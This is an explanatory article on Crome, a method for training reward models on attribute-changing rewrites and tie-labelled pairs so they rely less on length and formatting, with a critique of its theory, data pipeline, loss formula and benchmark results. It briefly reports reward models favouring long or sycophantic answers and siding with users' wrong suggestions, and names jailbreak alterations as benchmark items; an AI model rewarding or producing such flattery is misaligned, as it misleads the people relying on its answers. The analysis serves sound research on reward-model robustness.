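# Crome: training reward models on causal and neutral counterfactual pairs

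## Why reward models reward length and style, and what Crome assumes

Crome, short for Causally Robust Reward Modeling, is a method for training reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can steer it toward better ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), most of them then at Google DeepMind, introduced it in June 2025 in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A revised version appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Reward models often give high scores to answers that are long, neatly formatted or polite, whether or not they are good. Crome addresses this well-known fault by adding training data. A language model identifies the qualities that matter for a given prompt, such as accuracy, and rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model trains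 on these rewrites and on pairs of answers labelled "tie".

Reward models exist because people cannot rate every answer that a language model produces. Developers collect a limited number of comparisons from human or AI raters, fit a reward model to them, and then use it in place of the raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model trains on the reward model's scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt without further training, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest.

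### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the preferred one. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each answer A to a prompt Q a score s(Q, A), and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(A₁ beats A₂ | Q) = exp(s(Q, A₁)) / [exp(s(Q, A₁)) + exp(s(Q, A₂))]

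If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that raters prefer the first answer. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the raters' actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the raters preferred the first answer and 1.31 if they preferred the second. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

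A pairwise model (PairPM) reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs a single token, "A" or "B", for the better answer. It can compare the two texts directly, but it doesn't score each answer separately. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on both kinds of model.

Neither procedure uses the reason for a preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longer answer won 65 of every 100 comparisons because careful writers tend to write more. A Bradley-Terry model that ignored the content and always scored the longer answer 0.62 higher would reduce its average loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.647. Length would then be a spurious cue, which is a feature that is correlated with preferred answers in the data but doesn't make them better.

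The appendix of the 2026 paper has an example of where this leads. A user asks for a survey question about customer experience. The preferred answer is one question, on how likely the customer would be to recommend the product to a friend. The rejected answer is a numbered form of fourteen questions about a user interface, which opens with "Sure!" and closes with thanks. It is the wrong number of questions on the wrong subject, but it is long, formatted and courteous, and a reward model that has learned those cues may well rank it first. (The example is an illustration; Srivastava and colleagues attach no model's scores to it.)

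Best-of-N sampling makes such a mistake more likely to affect the final answer. If one in twenty of the language model's answers takes a needless form of this kind, the chance of at least one among 32 samples is about 81%, and the reward model will pick it.

Training has a similar effect. RLHF usually penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give the known solution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The ideal trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's original probability times exp(reward/β). If two answers are equally good but one earns an extra point for its bullet points, training with β at 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the bulleted one by e², or about 7.4.

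### Biases in current reward models

Much of the evidence that the Crome papers cite for this fault dates from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since cleaned their data with length in mind, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. On grade-school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a short and a long version of a correct one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. None of the five models picked the correct answer equally often in both cases, as an unbiased model would. An older model scored the long version higher, while several newer ones scored correct answers lower for being wordy, which suggests that their developers overcorrected.

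When a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Depending on the model, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on an answer's position in a list and, more weakly, on how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. Most of these tests use questions with checkable answers, so the results are weaker evidence about open-ended writing, where length and style can mislead reward models more easily.

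*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. Its test set is drawn from human votes on chatbot answers and includes only comparisons in which style and the human preference conflict. Five reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters picked the answer people preferred between 20% and 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures therefore measure how strongly style can override preference, not how often it does so in ordinary use.

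### RewardBench and reWordBench

The main test in both Crome papers is RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. For one Safety prompt about how to plan a kidnapping, the better answer is a refusal.

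reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025), applies 28 alterations to RewardBench items that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some are mechanical, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks or appending a random web address; others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, or target code, maths and safety prompts. Wu and colleagues had not released the data, so the Crome team rebuilt it from the published description, with OpenAI models doing the paraphrasing and translation, and reported results for 23 alterations. Its scores are therefore comparable with one another but not necessarily with those of other papers.

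### The causal picture

Crome starts from a diagram of how answers come to be good. An answer has causal attributes, which determine its quality for the prompt at hand, and spurious cues, which do not. The true reward R* is a function of the prompt and the causal attributes C(A) alone:

R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

Someone who already knows the prompt and an answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, would therefore learn nothing more about its quality from its length. Length may still correlate with quality in the data, because the diagram lets cues and causal attributes influence each other or share a common cause.

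There are many more spurious cues than causal attributes, and most of the cues are unknown. Crome works with five causal attributes per prompt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), a paper on formatting biases, measures spurious cues such as length, paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold type, but no such list can be assumed to be complete.

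Causal attributes and spurious cues also differ in stability. Srivastava and colleagues assume that if other raters judged answers written by other models, the link from causal attributes to reward would stay the same, while the links involving spurious cues might change. For example, if the strongest model in one data set often uses bullet points, bullet points will predict quality in that data set. They may not predict quality in data from other models, and a reward model that relied on them would then fail.

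The argument for intervening only on causal attributes is that neutralising other cues directly is difficult and risky. A developer has to list the cues first, and will miss some. Rewriting an answer to change only its style also risks changing its meaning. Even a successful correction can cause new problems. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of a small Llama model, its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither the increase in confidence nor the loss of accuracy appeared without the penalty. Crome doesn't need a list of cues. It changes a quality that someone can name, and uses pairs labelled as ties to discourage the reward model from relying on whatever else differs between two answers.

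In practice, which attributes count as causal depends on the prompt and on the oracle, the language model used to identify them. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the oracle lists format and conciseness among the five causal attributes. That is sensible for a request for a table, but it means Crome can't teach a reward model that formatting is always spurious. Any error in the oracle's list also goes straight into the training data.

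The stability assumption is also open to doubt, because raters disagree about quality itself. In one RewardBench item, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour. The benchmark counts a refusal as the better answer, and Srivastava and colleagues call this a "subjective boundary case".

### The theorem and its removal

The 2025 version supported the causal argument with a theorem about an idealised case in which every attribute and cue is a yes/no variable. The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and their pairwise products, with most weights at zero (a "sparse quadratic"). The reward model may fit a larger formula that also includes spurious cues. Each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and holds the others fixed. No spurious cue depends on a causal attribute, so flipping an attribute never changes a cue.

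The last condition does most of the work. If an answer and its rewrite always have the same length, length cannot explain why one is better, and every term made up purely of spurious cues cancels out of the comparison. Mixed terms, such as "accurate and long", remain. To separate these from the true causes, the theorem uses a form of regression that looks for the smallest total weight consistent with the data. The error in the recovered weights is then roughly proportional to

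W × (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m))

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious cues, m the number of rewritten pairs, and W the total size of the true weights outside the largest few. If there are no such weights, recovery is exact. The attraction of the result is that ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious cues to 10,000 raises the square-root term by only about 41%.

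Real rewrites break the condition. A figure caption in the 2025 paper mentions the length of a response "changing with clarity of response", and an appendix describes cues that get "dragged along" when a causal attribute changes. Conciseness is a clearer example, since making an answer more concise always makes it shorter. If length changes with clarity in nearly every pair, a model that only counts words gets those pairs right, and more pairs like these can't establish that clarity was the cause. Srivastava and colleagues rely on the tie-labelled pairs to separate length from clarity, but the theorem covers only the rewrites.

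The theorem differs from the method in two further ways. First, the regression fits the exact difference in true reward between two answers, whereas Crome's data record only which answer is better. Second, where pure spurious terms cancel, the rewrites contain no information about them, and the regression sets their weights to zero only because it favors small weights. Crome's neural network trains without that rule, and it also trains on the original preference pairs, in which length and quality are still correlated. The theorem reasonably explains why isolated changes are informative, but it does not establish that a model trained with Crome ignores spurious cues.

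The ICLR version leaves out the theory section and its proof. It keeps one remark, just after the training objective, about how the size of "the error vector" grows with the number of causal attributes, but it no longer defines that vector. The wording is also more careful. The framework is now "inspired by" a causal model rather than "grounded in" one, and the attributes are now those that are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be". The paper leaves formal guarantees that a model ignores spurious cues to future work.

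The headline results changed slightly between versions. In the June 2025 preprint and a poster at an ICML workshop on human feedback, Srivastava and colleagues reported RewardBench gains of 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on Safety and 7.2 on Reasoning over RRM, an earlier method that augments preference data with answers taken from other prompts. In the ICLR abstract, the gains are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1. The older figures match one set of results still listed in the ICLR appendix. The newer figures match averages over three training runs that were already in the main results table of the 2025 version.

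## Building the training pairs and training the model

Crome starts from an ordinary set of preference pairs. Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. They call it human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The oracle in the main experiments was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The appendix of the 2026 paper shows what the oracle did with one pair of answers to a request for a table of two causes of global warming. The preferred answer is a table on greenhouse gases and land use that explains how each warms the planet and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a similar table with less detailed explanations, and ends by referring to a missing "Table 1".

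### Naming the attributes

The oracle takes the question and both answers and lists five attributes for judging any answer to that question, with weights that add up to 1. For the global-warming prompt, these were accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). Neither the rewriting prompts nor the training loss uses the weights, so a pair that differs in conciseness counts as much as one that differs in accuracy.

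Next, the oracle lists five "causal elements" for each attribute, concrete features that raise or lower it. One element of accuracy is a correct account of how greenhouse gases trap heat. The prompt asks for mutually exclusive attributes, but the lists overlap. The reference to a missing table lowers both clarity and format, and leaving out essential details lowers completeness but raises conciseness. This overlap makes it hard to change one of these attributes in an answer without changing another.

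Nothing outside the oracle tests whether an attribute is causal. Srivastava and colleagues mention reviewing each list for coherence, but the verification prompts they print apply only to the rewrites. Format's status as a causal attribute is doubtful, since they also name formatting as a typical spurious attribute and use it as a deliberately bad rubric in one experiment.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the list depends on the oracle by comparing the attributes that Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, chose for 50 random UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-5.1 counted an average of 3.72 matches out of 5, and Gemini 3 Pro counted 3.52. These counts somewhat overstate the agreement, because two attributes on one list can match the same attribute on the other. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the paper reports five matches out of five, but they cover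 only three of Gemini's five attributes. Agreement between the two oracles, which both come from Google, also wouldn't reveal an error they share.

### Rewriting the answers

The oracle now rewrites the rejected answer five times, each time improving one attribute, and the preferred answer five times, each time making one attribute worse. It is instructed to change that attribute significantly and preserve everything else. Each rewrite forms a causal pair with the answer it came from, and the version with the better attribute is labeled as preferred.

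The table below summarises the ten rewrites, with approximate word counts. The rejected answer has about 65 words and the preferred answer about 135.

| Attribute | Rejected answer, improved | Preferred answer, made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explains the greenhouse effect and heat absorption by dark surfaces (95 words) | Gives false mechanisms, such as gases that "make the sky brighter" (125) |
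| Completeness | Adds a mechanism, an example and a caveat about other causes (105) | Leaves the description column empty (55) |
| Clarity | Adds a mechanism and an example (90) | Removes the mechanisms and the example (100) |
| Format | Adds an introductory sentence and drops the reference to "Table 1" (70) | Turns the table into running text (130) |
| Conciseness | Drops the header row and the reference to "Table 1" (55) | Adds padding and repetition (220) |

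A language model then compares each rewrite with its original. It returns "Pass" only if the intended attribute has changed noticeably and nothing else has. Nine of the ten rewrites pass. The conciseness upgrade fails, probably because it removes the table's header and little else. (The main text of the paper nonetheless shows a conciseness upgrade of this same answer as an example of a causal pair.)

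The check is also lenient. The completeness and clarity upgrades are nearly the same rewrite, since both add the same sentence about trapped heat and an example about deforestation. The padded version of the preferred answer passes even though a new error makes it less accurate as well as less concise. It first says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, and then that the planet warms because the sunlight "is reflected back".

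The procedure is less clear for safety prompts. The paper's template for making answers worse is labeled "Non-Safety", which implies a separate template for safety questions, but the appendix doesn't include one. This omission matters because Crome's largest benchmark gain is in the Safety category.

### Unintended changes in the rewrites

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute such as sentiment, so they studied what else changes when a language model rewrites text to alter that attribute. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it again. The second rewrite didn't restore the original distribution of rewards, because the rewriter had altered other features as well as sentiment. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos almost every time, whichever attribute it was supposed to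 change.

The remedy is to compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original. The rewriter has then corrected the typos in both texts, so the effect of the correction cancels. The cancellation is exact on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute.

Each of Crome's causal pairs compares an original with a single rewrite, a comparison that Reber and colleagues found to be biased. The design offers some protection because the rewrite is the preferred answer in upgrade pairs and the rejected answer in the others. If similar numbers of each kind remain after the later filtering, incidental changes from rewriting, such as fixed typos, appear about as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones.

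Changes that depend on direction are a bigger problem, and length is the obvious example. In the global-warming example, the preferred answer is longer in eight of the nine pairs that passed, though only by a few words in the two format pairs. The exception is the pair with the padded answer.

One example can't establish how common this is, but Srivastava and colleagues also plotted the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers across the data. The differences cluster more tightly around zero in the causal pairs than in the original data, and the researchers see no shift towards longer preferred answers. The plot is good evidence against large differences in length, but weaker evidence against small, regular ones, which a model can still learn from, because it runs from −600 to 600 and comes without an average or a count of how often the longer answer wins.

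Srivastava and colleagues also checked the upgraded answers for sycophancy and refusals. GPT-4.1 mini rated sycophancy (excessive praise of, or agreement with, the user) on a scale from 1 to 5, and the upgraded answers kept the low scores of the rejected answers they came from. For refusals, GPT-4.1 picked out prompts that asked for harmful help. The preferred answers in the original data refused 17.2% of these prompts, and the upgraded answers refused 21.3%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewrites can make a model more sensitive to safety. But the standard deviations over three samples were 9.5 and 13.3 points, so the 4.1-point difference could easily be chance.

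All three checks cover only features the researchers thought to name, so they can't rule out other side effects of rewriting, such as a recognisable Gemini style.

### Ties on unrelated prompts

Crome uses neutral pairs to counter side effects of this kind. To make one, it takes two answers to the same prompt, attaches them to an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. In the paper's example, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, and the new prompt asks how RS232 differs from RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer helps with the new question, so differences in length, tone or layout shouldn't make one better than the other.

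The two answers may be an original preference pair or a causal pair. In the 2025 version, Srivastava and colleagues explained that ties made from causal pairs target cues that change along with a causal attribute, such as length with clarity, while ties made from original pairs target cues in general. Making these pairs requires no rewriting, so it takes almost no work and can't introduce new content errors.

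The weakness is that in use a reward model mostly compares answers that are both relevant. Suppose that it scores answers by the formula

s(Q, A) = r(Q, A) × [q(Q, A) + c × length(A)]

where r is 1 for a relevant answer and 0 for an irrelevant one, q is quality and c is a bonus for length. On an unrelated prompt, both answers score 0 whatever the value of c. The model therefore satisfies every tie perfectly and still favours the longer of two relevant answers. The 2026 appendix comes close to conceding this when it describes the lesson of such ties as rewarding bullet points only if the answer is relevant.

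A neural network may not learn such a formula. If it prefers longer answers on every prompt, training on the ties will penalise that preference, and the easiest correction may be to reduce it everywhere. But the tie label alone doesn't require this. For relevant answers, the pressure against a length bias has to come from causal pairs in which the shorter answer wins, such as the pair with the padded table.

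Srivastava and colleagues also tried two kinds of neutral pair that keep the original prompt:

- **Paraphrases.** A language model rewords an answer, and the two versions form a tie. The risk is that the meaning shifts. The prompt also asks the model to maintain the style, which limits how much the spurious cues can vary.
- **Content-aligned rewrites.** A language model lists how the preferred and rejected answers differ on each causal attribute, then rewrites the rejected one to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style. The rewrite and the preferred answer form a tie. Srivastava and colleagues found the match in content imperfect, and cues that depend on content change along with it.

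Both address the case that unrelated prompts miss, but they may produce wrong labels. Standard Crome uses unrelated prompts because they gave the best average on RewardBench. A more direct approach constructs pairs around one known cue. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. This targets length bias among relevant answers, but a developer has to name the cue first, which Crome is meant to avoid.

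### What RRM had already done

The 2026 paper describes ties on unrelated prompts as a strategy "developed in this work", but Liu, Xiong and colleagues had already used them in *RRM* (2024). For each prompt, RRM takes the answers to two other randomly chosen prompts, which gives four off-topic answers. It labels each of the prompt's own two answers as better than each off-topic answer, which makes eight pairs. It labels every pair of off-topic answers as a tie, which makes six more. In two of those ties, both answers come from the same prompt, and these match the ties Crome produces when it attaches an original preference pair to an unrelated prompt.

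Crome adds rewrites that change an answer on one attribute at a time, and ties made from those rewrites. It leaves out RRM's eight pairs that set an on-topic answer against an off-topic one. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a reward model learns only a broad sense of relevance from those pairs, whereas it learns finer distinctions between relevant answers from rewrites.

The ties seem to have mattered little in RRM. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model without them and used it to train a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, that language model had a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7%, against 52.5% with the ties. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, it scored slightly higher without them (8.44 against 8.31). These results may not apply to Crome, where ties have to offset the side effects of rewriting and RRM's eight other pairs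 are absent.

Liu and colleagues also warned of a risk that applies to both methods. Some qualities, such as safety, matter whatever the prompt. If one answer is safe and the other gives dangerous instructions, labelling them a tie under an unrelated prompt may teach the model to ignore the danger. Liu and colleagues suggested using a safety model to screen such pairs in future work. The Crome papers don't describe any such screening.

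### Filtering, data size and cost

Five attributes and two answers give ten causal pairs for each original pair, and Crome creates about as many neutral pairs. With the originals, that makes 21 times the initial data, or roughly 1.26 million pairs. Many of them would teach the model nothing new, so Srivastava and colleagues filter them with a baseline reward model trained on the original pairs alone. If p is the baseline's probability that answer B beats answer A, a pair stays in the data when

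|p − t| > 0.2

The target t is 1 if the label marks B as better, 0 if it marks A as better, and 0.5 for a tie. RRM uses almost the same rule.

If the baseline gives a tie a probability of 0.85, the filter keeps the pair because 0.85 is 0.35 away from the target of 0.5. The baseline strongly prefers one of two irrelevant answers, and the ties are meant to correct this kind of preference. The filter drops a tie at 0.60, which is only 0.10 from the target. Among causal pairs, it drops only those that the baseline already gets right with a probability of at least 0.8.

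As a side effect, the filter concentrates labelling errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 causal pairs have the wrong label, and that the baseline confidently scores the better answer higher in 80% of pairs and has low confidence in the rest. The filter drops 760 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs but keeps all 50 mislabelled pairs, since the baseline's confident rankings never match a wrong label. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%, so the lenient verification earlier in the process is more harmful than it looks.

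After verification and filtering, the training set has about 210,000 pairs including the originals (about 230,000 elsewhere in the paper), roughly 3.5 times the size of the original data. This means that only about one in eight of the added pairs survives. The paper doesn't report the effect of each step separately or the final shares of causal and neutral pairs.

Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the rewrites cost $120, for 600,000 responses at $0.40 per million output tokens. This implies an average of 500 tokens per response. For comparison, they estimate that training RRM costs $300, for 15 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

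The $120 estimate covers 600,000 calls, but the prompts in the appendix imply about 1.6 million. Each original pair needs 26 calls: one to name the attributes, five to list their elements, ten to rewrite and ten to verify. The estimate also leaves out all input tokens and the cost of running the baseline over the augmented data. The full cost must have been higher, though at these prices it would still be small for an AI company.

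### The training loss

The reward model then trains on the original, causal and neutral pairs together, for a single pass through the data. Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus that of the second, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) be the Bradley-Terry probability that the first one wins. For original and causal pairs, with the better answer first, the loss is the usual −log σ(Δ). For a tie it is

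−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. At a gap of 0, the model gives each answer a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69, its minimum. At a gap of 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss rises to 1.13. Training therefore pulls the scores of tied answers together. For the pairwise model, Δ is the log-odds of the token "A" over "B", and the same formula pushes the two tokens towards equal probability.

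The formula for the total loss has a sign error. In the version that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2025, the tie term is subtracted from the rest, and the ICLR version repeats this in both the main text and the appendix. Taken literally, a gap of 2 would lower the total loss by 1.13 and a gap of 0 by only 0.69, so training would push tied answers apart without limit. The text beside the formula says that the aim is a gap near zero, which suggests a misprint and not a fault in the experiments. The form that matches this aim is

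L = Σ over original and causal pairs of [−log σ(Δ)] + λ × Σ over ties of [−½ (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ))]

The factor λ sets the weight of the ties. The experiments used λ = 1, which gives a tie the same weight as a preference pair, so the balance between sensitivity to quality and insensitivity to cues depends on how many pairs of each kind pass the filter.

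## How well the trained model ranks answers

In the main experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise reward models starting from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They trained each version three times. On RewardBench, the plain model, trained only on the original preference pairs, averaged 81.2%, RRM averaged 82.5%, and Crome averaged 87.8%. The standard deviations were 0.6 points or less, so random variation between runs can't explain Crome's lead.

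Safety and Reasoning account for over 90% of Crome's gain over RRM in the RewardBench average, which weights its four categories equally. Crome beat RRM by 12.4 points on Safety and 7.1 on Reasoning, but by only 1.3 on Chat-Hard and 0.4 on Chat, where all three models scored above 97%.

### Gains in other settings

The headline gains in the 2026 abstract are "up to" figures, all from this one setting. The table below shows Crome's gain over RRM, in points, for each of the six combinations of base model and reward model type. The two Gemma-2-9B rows are averages of three runs, and the others are single runs.

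| Base model and type | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +5.3 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | +2.0 | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +1.1 | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | +2.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +4.5 | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
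| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | +5.5 | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

The average gain ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 points, so "up to 5.3" slightly understates the largest gain and is far above the smallest. Chat scores fall in five of six settings, but this matters little because the falls amount to between three and eight of the category's 358 pairs. The falls on Chat-Hard, in three settings, are more worrying because this category contains the trick answers that a robust reward model should rank lower. The 3.3-point fall for the Gemma-2-9B Bradley-Terry model is several times the variation between runs.

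The large gains for Gemma-2-2B start from a very low base. The plain pairwise model averaged 53.8%, barely better than guessing, and Crome's Safety score of 55.1% is still close to chance.

### What the Safety and Reasoning scores measure

Part of the 12.4-point Safety gain comes from a weakness in the baseline. RRM lowered the pairwise model's Safety score from 77.5% to 74.7%, so Crome's gain over the plain model is 9.7 points. (In the Bradley-Terry version RRM raised Safety, and Crome beat the plain model by 14.8.)

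A reward model could also score about 66% on Safety by always preferring refusals. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) built the category from 740 pairs. In 490, the better answer is a refusal or another harmless reply to a harmful request. In the other 250, the question only sounds dangerous and the better answer helps. To reach 87.1%, Crome's model must have ranked at least 155 of those 250 pairs correctly, so it doesn't simply prefer refusals. Srivastava and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two kinds of question.

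Some of the remaining errors are disputable. In one item, a user "spiraling into a pit of despair" asks for emotional support. The benchmark counts as correct a reply that apologises, says it can't help and recommends a professional, but all three reward models ranked a warm reply with practical suggestions higher.

The Reasoning category has a different problem. Its code pairs set a correct program against a buggy one, but its maths pairs set a reference solution against a wrong solution from a version of GPT-4, so the two answers differ in authorship and style as well as in correctness. Lambert and colleagues' published results suggest that some models exploit this. A reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters ranked 95.1% of the maths pairs correctly but no more than 68% of the code pairs in any programming language. GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.3% on maths and at least 96% on code, and the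 small model is surely not better at maths than GPT-4 Turbo. Maths counts for half of the Reasoning score, so some of Crome's gain there could come from a preference for the style of the reference solutions.

### Altered prompts and answers

The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model trained with Crome beat RRM by 9.1 points on average on reWordBench, the rebuilt set of altered RewardBench items. It did better on 21 of 23 alterations. Averages elsewhere in the paper show a gain of 8.0 points instead. In the other five settings, the gain ranged from 3.0 to 8.4 points.

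Four alterations account for nearly three-quarters of the 9.1 points. Three are jailbreaks, which are instructions placed before a harmful request to make a model drop its rules. Crome gained 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points on these, but only 1.8 on another jailbreak. The other large gain, 24.5 points, came from swapping the answer formats in maths problems, so that the correct solution has the layout usually found in the wrong one. This is good evidence that Crome's model relies less than RRM's on at least one of the stylistic differences in the maths pairs.

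The median gain is smaller, at 5.6 points for paraphrasing, about the same as Crome's 5.3-point lead on unaltered RewardBench. For most alterations, Crome's model therefore keeps its existing lead and adds little to it.

Srivastava and colleagues also measured what percentage of its RewardBench accuracy each model loses on reWordBench. The loss was 21.8% for the plain pairwise model, 21.5% for RRM and 19.8% for Crome. For the Bradley-Terry versions, the losses were 19.8%, 20.8% and 18.8%, in the same order. This measure separates robustness from general accuracy, and it shows a small improvement for Crome. Calculating the loss from the paper's overall averages instead gives a larger improvement for the pairwise models, from 21.6% for RRM to 17.2% for Crome. The two calculations may differ because many alterations apply to only some of the RewardBench items.

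Crome's worst result was on appended code, where it scored 31.1 points below RRM. This alteration adds the wrong program to the end of the right one, and vice versa. Python doesn't run code that follows a function's return statement, so the first program still decides which answer is correct. Srivastava and colleagues don't explain the failure, and it doesn't recur in every setting. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the pairwise Crome model beat RRM by 19.8 points on the same alteration, but did worse than RRM on three of the four jailbreaks. The Gemma-2-9B Bradley-Terry model lost 18.9 points on one of the alterations that add the comment "# bad" to lines of code. Because the results vary this much, the averages are more trustworthy than the result for any single alteration.

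Crome did slightly worse than the baselines on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the data set it trained on. Its pairwise model scored 74.0%, against 74.6% for the plain model and 75.2% for RRM. One would expect a small drop in accuracy if the model had stopped using cues that help predict UltraFeedback's labels but fail elsewhere. The drop doesn't prove that this happened, since any shift in the training data could lower accuracy by half a point.

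### When the better answer is shorter

The most direct test of a surface cue uses RewardBench pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. Srivastava and colleagues set three minimum gaps in length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Plain model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
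| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The baselines get slightly worse as the gap widens, as expected from a length bias, while Crome's accuracy stays level. Crome's lead in the first row amounts to about 160 pairs. Its net lead over RRM on all 2,985 RewardBench pairs is roughly 165 to 240, depending on how the Reasoning gain splits between maths and code. So about two-thirds of its advantage, and possibly nearly all of it, is in pairs where the better answer is shorter.

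Removing a length bias would have this effect, but so would learning to prefer refusals, because a refusal is often a single sentence while the harmful answer beside it may be a list of steps. The paper doesn't break the 1,105 pairs down by category. Judging by the benchmark's make-up, refusals and other harmless replies to harmful requests could account for up to 490 of them, or 44%. The share could be as high as 64% among the 761 pairs with the widest gap. Pairs with harmful requests mainly test whether the model recognises harm.

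Refusals probably don't explain the whole result. Crome's net gain over RRM in the Safety category is about 92 pairs, well short of the 160 extra correct rankings. Unless Crome did worse than RRM on the harmless questions, at least 68 of those rankings came from other categories. They most likely came from maths rather than code, because a correct program and its buggy version seldom differ by 20 tokens. These are inferences from category totals, and a table of the length results by category would make them unnecessary.

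Crome's model doesn't seem to have developed the opposite bias either. The same totals imply that it ranks over 90% of the remaining pairs correctly, which would be hard for a model that simply scored shorter answers higher.

### Which training pairs matter

Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of Crome with different kinds of tie-labelled pairs, and one version without any. The table shows each version's gain over RRM in points, with the standard version in the second row.

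| Added training pairs | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Causal, and ties on unrelated prompts | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Causal, and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Causal, and content-aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Causal, and both unrelated-prompt and content-aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

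Training on the causal pairs alone gives 3.5 points of the 5.4-point average gain, including all of the gain on Safety and nearly all of the gain on Reasoning. Adding the ties on unrelated prompts gives the other 1.9 points, almost entirely by raising Chat-Hard from 7.0 points below RRM to just above it.

This may be because the worse answer in about half of Chat-Hard's 456 pairs is a reply to a slightly different instruction. That reply may be fluent and well organised, but it doesn't do what the user asked. Training on ties under unrelated prompts teaches a reward model to give no credit for fluency or organisation when an answer addresses the wrong question. RRM, which also trains on off-topic answers, scored 7.4 points higher than the plain model on Chat-Hard.

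The ties are meant to reduce reliance on style, but the standard ones didn't help on reWordBench, the benchmark closest to that aim. The model trained with them gained 8.1 points, compared with 9.2 for the model trained on causal pairs alone. The paper gives two figures for standard Crome's gain that differ by about as much, so it is safer to conclude that the standard ties made no difference than that they did harm. Ties that keep the original prompt produced larger gains, with 12.5 points for the content-aligned ones. This is consistent with the weakness of the standard ties, which never compare two relevant answers.

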